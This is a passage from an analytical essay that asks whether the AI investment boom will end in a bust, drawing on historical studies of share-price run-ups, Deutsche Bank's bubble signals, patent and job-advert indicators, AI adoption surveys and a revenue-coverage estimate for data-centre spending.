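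Even two clear cases would be weak evidence. If each boom had an even chance of ending in a bust, two in a row would both end that way one time in four. The boom of 2012 to 2022 went ten years without a bust. Someone who believes that booms must end in busts can reply that the third boom is still going and the bust will come, but that reply, like Amara's law, sets no time limit.

Both AI slumps were worst where one or two sponsors supplied most of the money and did not use the results every day. Deep learning avoided that position until 2022 because its main sponsors were also its main users. Such sponsors can still overspend, particularly if they start to build for customers they do not yet have.

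## Warnings from share prices and their false alarms

Share prices are public every trading day, so a steep rise is the easiest warning sign to notice. American technology shares rose steeply before the crash that began in 2000, but knowing how often a steep rise ends in a crash requires a base rate.

### Forty run-ups in American industries

The economist Eugene Fama, who shared the 2013 Nobel prize for work on asset prices, doubts that anyone can identify a bubble in advance. In his Nobel lecture he defined a bubble as an "irrational strong price increase that implies a predictable strong decline". *Bubbles for Fama* (Greenwood, Shleifer and You, 2018) tested his view using the share prices of American industries from 1926 to 2014.

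An industry counted as having a run-up when, over two years, its shares had at least doubled and had beaten the stock market by at least 100 percentage points. The shares also had to be up at least 50% over five years, which excluded industries that were only recovering from a slump. A crash meant a fall of at least 40% at some point in the next two years.

"Bubbles for Fama" found 40 run-ups in the share prices of US industries between 1928 and 2012, and 21 of them ended in a crash. An industry normally had a 14% chance of crashing within two years, so the risk after a run-up was nearly four times as high. In 31 other countries, 53 of 107 run-ups ended in a crash, compared with a usual rate of 24%.

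The risk of a crash rose with the size of the run-up in share prices. The crash and false-alarm counts below follow from the percentages Greenwood and colleagues published for American industries.

| Smallest rise that counts as a run-up | Run-ups | Crashes | False alarms | Average return over the next two years, compared with the market |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 168 | 34 (20%) | 134 | +3% |
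| 75% | 77 | 28 (36%) | 49 | +1% |
| 100% | 40 | 21 (53%) | 19 | 0% |
| 125% | 21 | 16 (76%) | 5 | −14% |
| 150% | 15 | 12 (80%) | 3 | −10% |

An investor who waited for a 150% rise would have had only three false alarms, but would have been warned of only 12 crashes instead of 34. The table omits crashes that came without a run-up, so it cannot show how many an investor would have missed altogether.

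The size of fall that counts as a crash makes little difference to the result. None of the 40 industries had a worst fall between 32% and 44%. A 30% threshold would give 22 crashes, and a 50% threshold would give 18. The two-year limit matters more. Greenwood and colleagues would have counted a bubble warning in 1996 as a false alarm if the industry crashed in 2000.

Run-ups in the shares of aircraft makers gave false alarms in 1939, 1954, 1965 and 1976, as none ended in a crash within two years. Software shares had three run-ups. They more than doubled again in the two years after the first, in August 1978, and rose another 42% after the second, in October 1992. After the third, in March 1999, they eventually fell 60%. Investors who had learned from the first two would have ignored the third, much as British railway shareholders ignored McCulloch's warning in 1846.

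The method would also have given a warning about electricity. Shares in electrical equipment makers reached the threshold in January 1929, and utility shares reached it in July, two months before they peaked. Both groups lost more than half their value within two years.

Greenwood and colleagues calculated these odds almost twenty years after the dot-com boom, so nobody could have looked them up at the time. Their list shows that an investor using the same method in March 1999 would have found 31 earlier run-ups, of which 14 (45%) had ended in a crash. The three most recent, all in October 1992, did not end in a crash.

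The sample is also effectively smaller than 21, because industries tend to crash together. Four of the 21 crashes followed run-ups in 1928 and 1929, and five followed run-ups in 1999 and 2000. The crashes form about eight episodes when grouped by date. An estimate of "about half" from so few episodes could easily be wrong by 15 percentage points or more.

### Why average returns look ordinary

Fama was right about average returns. In the two years after a run-up, the 40 industries earned an average of 0%, the same as the stock market as a whole. The 21 that crashed lost 42% on average, and the 19 that did not gained 46%, so the losses and gains almost exactly cancelled out.

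Matching the market was a poor result in those years, however. Over a typical two-year period, an industry earned 21% more than a safe government investment, but after a run-up it earned 10% less. Run-ups often came when the whole market was expensive, so an investor who moved from the fast-rising industry into other shares would have done little better on average.

Timing also helps explain why a crash need not mean a large loss for someone who bought at the warning. In the 21 cases that crashed, prices peaked an average of six months after the run-up reached the threshold, rising another 30% in that time. An investor who put $100 into computer hardware shares at the end of March 1999 would have had $213 in August 2000 and $68 in March 2001. Someone who instead bet $100 on a fall would have been down $113 at the peak, and many such investors run out of money or patience before prices fall.

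Sometimes investors who ignored a warning still made money. Shares in precious metals companies reached the threshold in December 1979, rose another 108% in nine months and then fell 48%. The fall counts as a crash, so the warning counts as correct, but an investor who ignored it was up 9% after two years. Government bills would have paid more, since interest rates were very high. In Germany, shares in one sector reached the threshold in March 1998, 23 months before the peak, and went on to gain 107%.

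### Features that separated crashes from false alarms

Investors know more than the size of the rise, so Greenwood and colleagues checked eleven other features when each run-up reached the threshold. Four of the clearest differences appear below, along with trading volume, which differed little.

| Feature at the time of the warning | Industries that crashed | Industries that did not |
|---|---|---|
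| Change in volatility rank over the past year | Up 9 points | Down 3 points |
| Companies that had issued new shares in the past year | 34% | 22% |
| Acceleration of prices | 1.23 | 0.91 |
| Price of the whole market relative to past profits (CAPE) | 25 | 19 |
| Trading volume rank | 67 | 70 |

Volatility measures how much share prices jump from day to day, and the rank compares an industry's companies with all others on a scale of 0 to 100. Companies issue more shares when prices are high, partly because each new share then raises more money. CAPE, the cyclically adjusted price-earnings ratio, divides share prices by average profits over the previous ten years.

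Acceleration measures how much of a price rise came late. Suppose share prices in two industries both rise from 100 to 200 in two years. If one industry's prices reached 150 after the first year, its acceleration is 2.0 − 1.5 = 0.5. If the other's reached only 110, its acceleration is 2.0 − 1.1 = 0.9, and history suggests it is the riskier of the two.

Crashes were also more common when the youngest companies' shares had risen the most. The average age of companies was a less useful sign. Greenwood and colleagues describe young companies as a warning, which holds in their international data, but in their American data the industries that crashed had older companies on average. Sales growth was high in nearly all the American run-ups, so it gave investors little reason to ignore one.

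Testing eleven features raises the risk of false discoveries. If none were related to crashes and each had an independent 5% chance of looking significant by luck, the chance of at least one looking significant would be about 43% (1 − 0.95¹¹). Greenwood and colleagues describe a strict correction for this. Under it, no feature in the American crash comparisons is significant at the usual 5% level, although acceleration misses very narrowly. Under a less strict correction, at least five features still predicted later returns. Several also worked as predictors abroad, which is better evidence, although many of the foreign booms happened at the same time as the American ones.

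### Pure plays, novices and a shared story

In *Bubbles and Crashes*, Goldfarb and Kirsch tried to work out which kinds of technology are likely to produce a bubble. They built their model on 58 technologies, ranging from vulcanised rubber in 1840 to the hovercraft in 1955, and then applied it to 30 more recent ones, including personal computers and laparoscopic surgery. Some descriptions of the book give the combined total of 88.

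The model has four factors:

- **Uncertainty.** Investors cannot tell how companies will make money from the invention, even if it works.
- **Pure plays.** Investors can buy shares in companies whose fortunes depend almost wholly on the technology. Tesla is a purer bet on electric cars than General Motors, for example.
- **Novice investors.** Inexperienced people can buy the shares and find the product easy to relate to.
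- **A shared story.** A dramatic event, repeated in the press, leads many investors to believe the same account of the future.

Goldfarb and Kirsch used press coverage and histories to judge how strongly the factors applied to each technology, then ranked the technologies by how likely a bubble was. They compared this ranking with what had happened to share prices, using a measure of speculation they call frothiness. They distinguish a boom and bust, which is any sharp rise and fall, from a bubble, in which inexperienced investors drove up prices and were fooled.

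The telephone shows why public access to shares matters. In 1879 shares in National Bell with a face value of $100 sold for only $50. Within months, after Bell settled a dispute with the telegraph company Western Union, the last of them sold for $600. But 12 people owned more than half of the 8,500 shares, and the other owners' average holding was worth about three years' wages, so few members of the public could take part. Once shares traded more freely, the price rose from $145 in October 1881 to $296 in March 1883, halved by summer 1884, then recovered to between $200 and $230. Goldfarb and Kirsch found a mild boom and bust in the telephone and a much larger one in radio. Shares in the Radio Corporation of America rose from $43 in January 1926 to $568 in September 1929, then fell to $15 in 1932. Insulin produced no speculation, although it changed medicine.

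The factors are sensible, but applying them takes judgment, and Goldfarb and Kirsch already knew how each case had ended. *New Book Identifies Four-Factor Model for Predicting Next Crash* (2019), a press release from their university, claims that the factors helped to separate speculation from reasonable risk "in every instance", but one chapter of the book discusses technologies for which the model predicted a bubble that never came.

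All four factors apply to AI to some degree. Uncertainty is high because investors cannot yet tell whether a few companies will dominate or whether cheap models will become interchangeable. ChatGPT's launch in 2022 gave investors a shared story. The other two factors became stronger in 2026. Cox (2026) writes in *AI IPOs 101*, a report for Deutsche Bank, that OpenAI's funding round in March included some individual investors. OpenAI and its rival Anthropic both filed confidentially in June to sell shares to the public. Cox expected the sales to strengthen one factor by giving investors a pure-play benchmark for the industry, but also to reduce uncertainty, because the companies would have to publish detailed accounts.

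### A boom and bust without foolish investors

*Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices* (Pástor and Veronesi, 2009) explains how share prices can rise and fall sharply even if nobody makes a mistake. In its model, nobody knows how productive a new technology will be, and investors learn by watching companies use it on a small scale.

At that stage, a failure would hurt only the few companies involved. Investors can protect themselves by owning many other shares, so they do not demand a high return for the risk. Good early results raise expected profits and therefore share prices, but they also make it more likely that the whole economy will adopt the technology. Once that happens, a disappointment would hurt almost every company, and owning other shares no longer gives much protection. Investors then demand a higher return, so they pay less for the same expected profit.

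The invented example below treats a share's price as its expected yearly profit divided by the return that investors require.

| Stage | Expected profit per share | Required return | Share price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small trials | $4 | 8% | $50 |
| Good results | $8 | 8% | $100 |
| Adoption across the economy | $8 | 12% | $67 |

The share price falls by a third even though the technology is succeeding and expected profits have not changed. Pástor and Veronesi predict the sharpest rises and falls for technologies that are very uncertain and spread quickly. They found support for their model in American railways from 1830 to 1861 and in the internet from 1992 to 2005.

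The pattern appears only for technologies that the economy ends up adopting, and nobody knows in advance which ones those are, so an investor at the time could not have profited by betting on a fall. Greenwood and colleagues accept that a high crash rate is consistent with this account. Their finding that volatility and share issues predicted low returns is harder to reconcile with it, because sensible investors should demand higher returns when risk rises.

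The model also leaves out the errors of British railway investors, who overlooked public figures on travel demand, and American fibre companies, which planned for internet traffic that did not exist. Learning and changing risk may explain part of the falls in share prices, but not why so many people relied on numbers that a careful reader could have disproved.

### A test for explosive prices

Phillips, Wu and Yu (2011), in *Explosive Behavior in the 1990s Nasdaq*, took a statistical approach that needs no judgement about stories or novices. They tested whether a price was growing in a way that feeds on itself. In simplified form, the test estimates one number, d, in this equation:

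change in price this month = d × last month's price + random movement

If d is zero, the price moves without any pattern, as economists expect in an efficient market. If d is below zero, the price tends to return to a normal level. If d is above zero, the price is explosive, meaning that the higher it goes, the faster it tends to rise. With d at 0.04, for example, a share at $100 would rise by an average of $4 in a month, and the same share at $200 by an average of $8.

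Phillips, Wu and Yu repeated the test, adding one month of data each time. They dated the start of the boom to the first month in which the evidence for explosive growth passed a set threshold. They also ran the test on dividends, because explosive prices would be reasonable if the money paid to shareholders was growing explosively too, but they found that it was not.

The test dates the start of explosive growth in the Nasdaq index to mid-1995, almost five years before the peak. That was also more than a year before December 1996, when Alan Greenspan, the chairman of the Federal Reserve, asked in a speech whether "irrational exuberance" had pushed up share prices.

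That date was far too early as a signal to sell. The Nasdaq index was close to 1,000 in mid-1995 and passed 5,000 in March 2000. In September 2002, after falling 77% from its peak, it was still above 1,100. Someone who sold in mid-1995 would never have been able to buy back at a lower price. The test uses only past prices, so an analyst in 1995 would have had the data to run it, but Phillips, Wu and Yu had not yet invented it.

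### Deutsche Bank's five signals for AI

Deutsche Bank analysts applied share-price signals to AI in a study of 19 technologies over more than 200 years, from railways to semiconductors. *AI股大幅回撤逼近*, published by the Chinese news agency Cailianshe (财联社) on 1 December 2026, lists the five signals and their thresholds. "Leading shares" are shares in the companies at the forefront of a technology.

| Signal | Threshold | Met for AI? |
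|---|---|---|
| Price rise | Leading shares double in two years | Yes |
| Lead over the market | Leading shares beat other shares by at least 50% over the same two years | Yes |
| Valuation | CAPE is more than 1.5 times its 20-year average | Yes |
| Dominance of the biggest companies | An index weighted by company size beats one that counts every leading company equally, by 25% over two years | No |
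| More companies | The number of leading shares doubles in three years | No |

In past technology cycles with three signals, leading shares fell by a median of 67% from peak to trough. The analysts wrote that large falls had been more likely when there were more signals, but they did not think a crash would follow automatically. Past collapses usually needed an outside trigger, such as a recession or tighter lending, and the analysts thought neither was likely soon. They also saw few of the bankruptcies and forced mergers that usually come with a collapse.

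In *Achtung*, the German financial journalist Werther (2026) lists different signals as met: strong share performance, high valuations and growing stock market concentration. Cailianshe's list is more reliable because it gives a threshold for each signal. Deutsche Bank did treat concentration as a concern. AI companies made up about 30% of the value of the 100 largest American companies, a share that only railways had exceeded, at nearly 80%. But the AI share had fallen from 37% in 2025, so concentration was not growing by that measure.

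The 67% figure measures the size of past falls, not the chance that one will happen. Deutsche Bank's sample is also very small. A technology can have zero to five signals, so if the 19 technologies were spread evenly across those six counts, only about three would have had exactly three signals, and their median would simply be the middle case.

The signals also overlap, because shares that have doubled will usually have beaten the market too. Meeting both thresholds is therefore closer to one piece of evidence than two. Greenwood and colleagues' larger sample gives a rough idea of how strong that evidence is. An industry that has doubled and beaten the market by 50 points falls between their 50% group, of which 20% crashed within two years, and their 100% group, of which 53% did. By this measure, AI's chance of a crash is higher than usual but could still be below one half.

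Deutsche Bank also gave a timetable, which makes its work easier to check. The timetable is based on seven information technologies, according to *Deutsche Bank*, an Italian news report by Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor. Their shares beat the market by 10% to 28% a year for the first five years. Their lead peaked after about 5.4 years, and they lost about half of it between the fifth and tenth years. On the same timetable, counting from ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, the lead of AI shares would peak around spring 2028.

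Losing half the lead would hurt late buyers much more than early ones. Suppose AI shares beat the market by 20% a year for five years (an invented figure within Deutsche Bank's range). An early buyer would then have about 2.5 times as much as someone who bought the whole market. If the shares then lost half their lead, the early buyer would still have about 1.75 times as much, but someone who bought at the end of the fifth year would be 30% behind the market.

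Seven technologies are too few to predict a date to within a year or two, and AI share prices may move within that time. They had been falling since mid-October 2026, which Deutsche Bank's analysts thought had brought AI back in line with earlier technologies. The analysts also warned that a boom in a technology's shares can be at a late stage while the technology itself is still at an early one.

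Deutsche Bank earns money from trading and from helping companies to sell shares, so it benefits when investors act, whether they buy or sell. Five days before the warning, *Tech-Aktien im Fokus* (2026), on the German site finanzen.net, reported that the bank expected technology shares to stop falling soon and the S&P 500, the main American share index, to reach 9,000. Both views could be right, since they cover different periods. But a bank that publishes a hopeful forecast and a warning in the same week can later point to whichever proved correct.

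### Why the base rates disagree

In the largest sample, which Warren and Gildea describe, three in four of about 200 buildout booms ended in a bust. That rate is higher than Greenwood and colleagues found, and far higher than Goetzmann found for whole national stock markets.

| | What they counted | What counts as a bad ending | Share that ended badly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goetzmann | National stock markets that had doubled | The whole gain disappears | About 10% |
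| Greenwood and colleagues | American industries that had doubled in two years and beaten the market by 100 points | Prices fall 40% within two years | 53% |
| Warren and Gildea | Technology booms that needed a buildout | A bust, with a median fall of 58% within three years of the peak | About 75% |

Part of the gap comes from different definitions of a crash. If a market doubles from 100 to 200 and then falls 40%, it stands at 120. Greenwood and colleagues would call that a crash, while Goetzmann would not, because the market has kept 20 points of its gain. A whole market also includes many industries, so a collapse in one lowers the average less.

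Unlike Greenwood and colleagues' rate, Gildea's has no deadline. The 58% fall happened within three years of the peak, but the peak could come at any time, so someone who sold at the start of a boom could have had to wait many years to be proved right. The 58% also describes only the booms that ended in a bust, so the typical outcome for all 200 booms was milder.

Gildea's result also depends on which episodes he included. He looked only at technologies that needed large construction projects, where companies must spend heavily before they know how many customers they will have, so his sample is the closest match to AI data centres. But deciding which historical episodes count as booms takes judgement, and busts leave behind more newspaper stories and court records than quiet successes do. If his sources missed 50 booms that ended without a bust, the true rate of busts would be 150 out of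 250, or 60%.

Gildea's examples of busts include British bicycle makers in the 1890s and American nuclear power in the 1970s, although people still ride bicycles and use nuclear electricity. Warren and Gildea think AI resembles past busts in that investors can buy shares in companies focused on it and outside lenders provide much of the money for construction. An important difference, they think, is that customer demand has so far kept up with construction. Their publisher, Exponential View, also produces an investment newsletter about AI for professionals, so it gains from interest in the question, although not obviously from one answer over the other.

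## Early signs that a technology would last

Share prices do not show whether a technology will last, so economists have looked for better evidence in patents, job adverts and surveys of users. Most were trying to identify general purpose technologies, but a technology can last without being one. *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, a Brookings Institution working paper, uses the light bulb as an example. Light bulbs raised productivity growth as they spread, but the effect faded once the market was full.

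### Patents and their citations

A patent lists earlier patents that its invention builds on. These citations limit what the new inventor can claim, and a patent examiner has the final say over the list. Hall and Trajtenberg (2004), in *Uncovering GPTs with Patent Data*, used citations to measure how many technical fields had drawn on an invention. Their generality index is:

generality = 1 − the sum of the squared shares of citations from each field

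| Invented patent | Citations it received | Generality | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 from chemistry, 3 from medicine, 2 from textiles, 1 from electronics | 1 − (0.16 + 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.01) = 0.70 | 0.78 |
| B | 9 from chemistry, 1 from medicine | 1 − (0.81 + 0.01) = 0.18 | 0.20 |
| C | 1 from chemistry, 1 from medicine | 1 − (0.25 + 0.25) = 0.50 | 1.00 |

Young patents tend to score too low because they have few citations, which can come from only a few fields. Hall and Trajtenberg multiply the index by N ÷ (N − 1), where N is the number of citations. This correction is right on average, but it gives patent C a perfect score from just two citations.

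Hall and Trajtenberg started with three million American patents and focused on the 780 most cited. Chemical patents tended to score highest on generality, partly because the US Patent Office splits chemistry into many closely related classes, so citations from similar subjects look like citations from different fields. Hall and Trajtenberg then kept only patents in the top fifth on three measures: their own generality, the generality of the patents that cited them, and the later growth of their patent class. Twenty patents passed, and 18 of them concerned computing and communications. The other two covered a process used in papermaking and sewage treatment, and absorbable surgical stitches.

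Hall and Trajtenberg called this a "qualified success". But computing patent classes were already growing fastest, so the third measure alone made their patents likely to pass.

Citations also arrive too late to help a forecaster. Siemens applied for a patent on computer design in 1976. Almost nobody cited it until after it expired in 1994, and it then received more than 200 citations. In Hall and Trajtenberg's data, average generality falls steeply for patents from about 1993 onwards, but only because later inventors had less time to cite them. Researchers usually want about ten years of citations before they trust the result.

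Judging a technology too long afterwards can also mislead. In 2004 the economists Petra Moser and Tom Nicholas examined patents that listed American companies had obtained in the 1920s. They found that the electrical patents were no more general than others, and rejected the idea that electricity was a general purpose technology. But they measured generality with citations from 1976 to 2002, half a century later. An engineer designing an electric toothbrush in 1990 had little reason to cite a motor patent from 1925. *In defense of electricity as a General Purpose Technology* disputes their conclusion with data from Swedish industry.

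*Unravelling the Trail of a GPT* (Petralia, 2017) used patents from the period when electricity was spreading. Electrical inventions rose from about 1% of American patents in 1850 to almost 10% in 1930, but their share fell from 6.5% in 1890 to 5.3% in 1900, while American factories were rapidly adding electric motors. Someone who relied on patents in 1900 could have concluded that electricity was fading. The share would also have been hard to calculate then, because Petralia used modern patent categories, and the Patent Office re-sorts old patents whenever it changes its classes.

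Petralia's later paper, *Mapping General Purpose Technologies with Patent Data*, scores a technology on how fast its number of patents grows, how many kinds of product and process use it, and how well it combines with other technologies. A textile patent that mentions electric motors, for example, counts towards electricity's range of uses. *GPT Indicators* (Petralia, 2020) gives yearly scores for every American patent class since 1920.

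These measures don't need later citations, so a forecaster could calculate them once the Patent Office grants the patents, on average about three years after inventors apply. Electricity passes Petralia's 2017 test, but Petralia chose it as the most familiar example and would have doubted the measures if it had failed. The result shows that the measures can recognise a known general purpose technology, which is easier than identifying one in advance.

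Patents gave little early sign of AI's later growth. *Automation and related technologies* (Santarelli, Staccioli and Vivarelli, 2022) studied all American patent applications from 2002 to 2019 and concluded that the new knowledge in robotics and AI did not represent a technological revolution. The data ended three years before ChatGPT was released.

### Job adverts from 2010 to 2019

Companies often need to hire people before they can use a technology, so job adverts can appear years before the resulting patents. Goldfarb, Taska and Teodoridis (2022), in *Could Machine Learning be a General Purpose Technology*, searched 202 million American job adverts for 21 technologies from Gartner's charts. (This is Avi Goldfarb, not the Goldfarb who studied bubbles with Kirsch.) They checked how evenly the adverts were spread across industries, how many and what share were for research jobs, and how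 evenly those research jobs were spread.

They measured spread with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if every industry has an equal share and close to 1 if one industry has nearly everything. The table shows six of the technologies.

| | Adverts, 2010 | Adverts, 2019 | Gini, 2010 | Gini, 2019 | Research jobs, 2010 | Research jobs, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning | 7,255 | 152,002 | 0.78 | 0.65 | 13.6% | 13.0% |
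| Cloud computing | 88,591 | 590,189 | 0.68 | 0.62 | 1.0% | 1.9% |
| Service-oriented architecture | 20,794 | 27,608 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.8% | 1.3% |
| Web 2.0 | 20,246 | 3,627 | 0.71 | 0.83 | 1.5% | 3.8% |
| 3D printing | 196 | 12,532 | 0.91 | 0.75 | 10.2% | 12.5% |
| Nanotechnology | 1,143 | 1,081 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 22.0% | 40.8% |

Job adverts in 2010 would have been a misleading sign of which technology would last. Web 2.0, a label for websites whose users supply the content, had nearly three times as many as machine learning, across more industries. By 2019 its adverts had fallen by 82%, while those for machine learning had grown 21-fold. Some of that fall may reflect a change of vocabulary, since employers could stop using the name and still build such websites.

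The share of research jobs did separate the two in 2010. But it was even higher for nanotechnology, and employer demand for nanotechnology was no higher in 2019 than in 2010. Service-oriented architecture, a way of building software from reusable parts, was as widespread as machine learning in 2019, but hardly any of its jobs were in research. A forecaster therefore needed both signs. Machine learning was the only technology in the top five on all four measures in 2019.

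Goldfarb and colleagues also tested whether job adverts predicted patents five years later. All four measures helped predict the number of patents, even after allowing for how many each technology already had. Only the spread of research jobs helped predict how many fields those patents would cover.

Goldfarb and colleagues published the ranking in February 2022, nine months before ChatGPT, so it counts as a forecast. Machine learning was already a popular candidate, but they made a more daring forecast that blockchain, 3D printing and nanotechnology, among others, were unlikely to become general purpose in their current form. All three had supporters who disagreed. The method only ranks technologies against each other, and no score marks when one becomes general purpose. It can also miss a technology that is too young. The researchers admit that machine learning would not have stood out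 in 2010.

### What companies tell investors

Managers of listed companies discuss their results with investors in quarterly earnings calls. Kalyani, Bloom and colleagues (2024), in *The Diffusion of New Technologies*, searched 321,373 of these calls, along with patents and job adverts, for 1,286 technologies. Managers mentioned 276 of the technologies in more than 100 calls each, and those 276 accounted for 77% of the adverts that named any of the technologies.

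Investors can read earnings calls almost immediately, but this finding does not show that managers talked about a technology before companies hired for it, because the calls and job adverts cover overlapping years. The sample also leaves out most failures, because it includes only technologies with heavily cited patents and a Wikipedia page with the right kind of sections. The study therefore cannot show how many of the technologies that managers once praised later vanished.

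Where a technology came from was a faster clue. Five urban areas, including San Jose and San Francisco, produced 47% of the patents that mentioned the most discussed technologies and about 25% of those that mentioned the least discussed. But this may be because investors pay more attention to Silicon Valley's inventions.

At the rate Kalyani and colleagues measured, a technology's jobs would take more than 50 years to spread from these places evenly across the country. The share of those jobs that require a degree falls from about 57% at first to about 50% after 30 years. Both trends can confirm that a technology is becoming ordinary, but they are too slow to guide an investor.

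### How quickly people adopted each technology

Adoption is the most direct sign that people want a technology, but comparisons of its speed depend heavily on the starting date. The electricity and computer figures below are from Jovanovic and Rousseau, and the internet figure is from Pew's surveys. The figure for people using generative AI at work is from Allen (2026), *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*. The figure for firms is from the Census Bureau's business survey, as reported by the trade news site TechInformed.

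| In the United States | Counting from | Years later | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homes with electricity | 1894 | 35 | Nearly 70% |
| Homes with a personal computer | 1971 | 32 | Similar to electricity at the same age |
| Adults online | 1995 | 5 | About half |
| People using generative AI for work | 2022 | 3 | About 41% |
| Firms using any AI | 2022 | About 3½ | Just over 21% |

Generative AI looks like the fastest technology to spread partly because its adoption is measured from ChatGPT, a finished product. Jovanovic and Rousseau measure the computer's adoption from Intel's first microprocessor, but affordable home computers arrived only in the 1980s. Kalyani and colleagues date machine learning to 1994. Measured from then, AI took more than 30 years to reach a fifth of firms.

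Technologies also spread faster when they are easy to start using. Homes needed a wire from the street to use electricity, and running one to a farm was expensive. Buyers of early home computers had to learn how to use them. ChatGPT ran on phones and computers that people already owned. Falling prices mattered less than one might expect. Homes adopted electricity and computers at a similar pace, even though computing became about 10,000 times cheaper in the last four decades of the twentieth century and electricity only about ten times cheaper over most of that century.

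The speed of adoption does not reliably show whether a technology will last. New York's plank roads spread quickly but soon rotted, whereas electricity succeeded in American factories despite slow adoption.

### What counts as using AI

"Adoption" can mean at least four things. Out of 100 hypothetical firms, 60 might have tried an AI tool, 21 might have used one in the past two weeks, 12 might pay for one, and four might rely on one for their main work. A headline could report any of these as the adoption rate. The number of firms that have ever tried a tool cannot fall, even if every firm gives it up, so detecting a fad requires a measure that can fall, such as recent use or payment. Electricity figures have the same problem, because a home with a single bulb counted as connected, and affordable electrical appliances became common only after 1915.

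The U.S. Census Bureau asks firms whether they have used AI in the past two weeks, which comes closer to measuring regular use than asking whether they have ever tried it. Between 17% and 20% said yes from December 2025 to early May 2026, according to the bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). By August the share ranged from about a fifth of the smallest firms to more than a third of the largest, according to *Dror Poleg's Data Dashboard*. Like Gartner's survey of AI agents, this one does not distinguish light users from heavy ones.

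The answer also depends on whether one counts firms or workers. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau study by Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, found that 18% of firms used AI around the end of 2025, but that those firms employed 32% of workers. The 41% figure for generative AI at work comes from the Real-Time Population Survey, which the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming use to track adoption. Because 41% is more than 32%, some people probably use AI for work at firms that reported not using it, although the surveys differ in whom they cover and what they ask.

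Changes to survey questions can also distort comparisons over time. Allen reports that the share of firms using AI grew by 68% in the year to September 2025. In November the Census Bureau broadened its question from AI used to produce goods or services to AI used in any business function. Poleg charts the two versions separately because some of the jump between them came from the new question.

Firms' plans help predict AI use about six months ahead. At the beginning of 2025, around 9% of firms expected to use AI within six months, and Federal Reserve (2026) researchers found that actual use at the end of June was in line with that. Earlier plans were less reliable. TechInformed describes a study by the Bureau of Economic Analysis, a government statistics agency, of firms' forecasts from the third quarter of 2023. Firms expected the share using AI to grow by more than a quarter in six months,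 but it grew by 14%. In late 2025, just over 20% expected to be using AI within six months, and just over 21% were.

### How early each sign came for machine learning

Machine learning shows when each sign became available and how much it could tell a forecaster.

Kalyani and colleagues chose 1994 as machine learning's starting date, the first year in which it had enough patents and then grew by at least 10% a year for five years. Nobody could have applied that test before 1999, and it would not have singled out machine learning, because 1,285 other technologies also passed.

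In 2010, job adverts would have shown machine learning as a small field with an unusually high share of research jobs, much like 3D printing. By 2019, three years before ChatGPT, its research jobs had spread more evenly across industries than those of any unrelated technology in the study. This was the earliest sign that clearly distinguished machine learning from its rivals. Surveys of generative AI users could only confirm its appeal, because they needed a product that many people could already try. Patent citations are slower still, since patents from 2019 will not have ten years of citations until 2029.

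Few people could have used the job adverts at the time. Burning Glass Technologies, which collected them, had the data in 2019, but the public did not see the ranking until February 2022.

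## Can revenue pay for the buildout? The calculation for AI data centres

About a fifth of American firms use AI, but that does not show whether users pay enough to cover the cost of the data centres. British railways were busy in 1851 and still earned only 77% of what their owners needed. The same coverage calculation works for data centres if it includes depreciation, because chips lose their value within a few years while railway track lasts for decades:

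coverage = yearly revenue from final customers ÷ (depreciation + running costs + return on capital)

Final customers are the people and businesses that use AI. The definition leaves out sales between AI companies and their suppliers.

### What one year of spending has to earn

Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft plan more than $740 billion of capital spending in 2026. Global Rift's *The AI Boom Has a Payback Problem, Not a Demand Problem* (2026) gives up to $205 billion for Alphabet, about $220 billion for Amazon and up to $145 billion for Meta, leaving roughly $170 billion for Microsoft.

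If everything the four companies buy lasts five years and investors want 10% a year, depreciation is $148 billion a year and the return is $74 billion. The companies therefore need $222 billion a year in revenue from this spending, plus enough to cover power and staff. A three-year life raises the $222 billion to $321 billion, and an eight-year life lowers it to about $167 billion.

This simple method slightly overstates the cost, because investors have less money at stake as depreciation pays them back. Equal yearly payments, as on a mortgage, would come to $195 billion over five years. The figures below use the simple method because it is easier to check.

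Buildings last much longer than chips, however. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026), a Brookings Institution paper, puts the cost of a typical 200-megawatt AI campus at $8.2 billion. About two-thirds of that pays for computing equipment and one-third for buildings and power supply. At that cost of $41 billion per gigawatt, $740 billion would buy about 18 gigawatts.

The table applies this split to the whole $740 billion. It assumes that buildings last 20 years, electricity costs 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, and staff, repairs and insurance cost 3% of the investment each year.

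| $ billion a year | Chips last 3 years | Chips last 5 years | Chips last 8 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depreciation on computing equipment | 164 | 99 | 62 |
| Depreciation on buildings and power supply | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 10% return on capital | 74 | 74 | 74 |
| Electricity | 13 | 13 | 13 |
| Staff, repairs and insurance | 22 | 22 | 22 |
| **Total** | **285** | **220** | **183** |

Electricity is a small part of the total cost, although it often decides where companies can build. How long the chips last matters far more, and nobody knows that yet for chips bought in 2026.

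Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026) caution in *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, a Federal Reserve note, that big technology companies' capex is not all for AI. Amazon, for example, also builds warehouses. They add that leasing makes the headline figure harder to interpret. The four companies do not publish a full split, so any figure for AI's share is an assumption. If three-quarters of the spending is for AI and the chips last five years, the AI part has to earn about $165 billion a year. That falls to about $91 billion if half is for AI and the chips last eight years, and rises to $285 billion if all of it is for AI and the chips last three years.

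### What customers pay now

Data-centre owners need to receive the $165 billion. Final customers have to pay more than that, because AI companies also have to cover researchers, sales staff and other costs.

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October before the company sold shares to the public, made it possible to estimate how much more than the data-centre costs customers would have to pay. According to the research firm Sacra, Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter was 1.72 times its spending on computing and infrastructure, down from 2.08 times in the second. Anthropic blamed the fall mainly on $5 billion of expensive short-term computing. The spending includes more than answering customers' requests, so the ratio is not a profit margin on each sale, but it suits this calculation because someone has to pay for all the computing. At a ratio of 1.72, customers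 would have to pay $284 billion a year to support $165 billion of data-centre costs.

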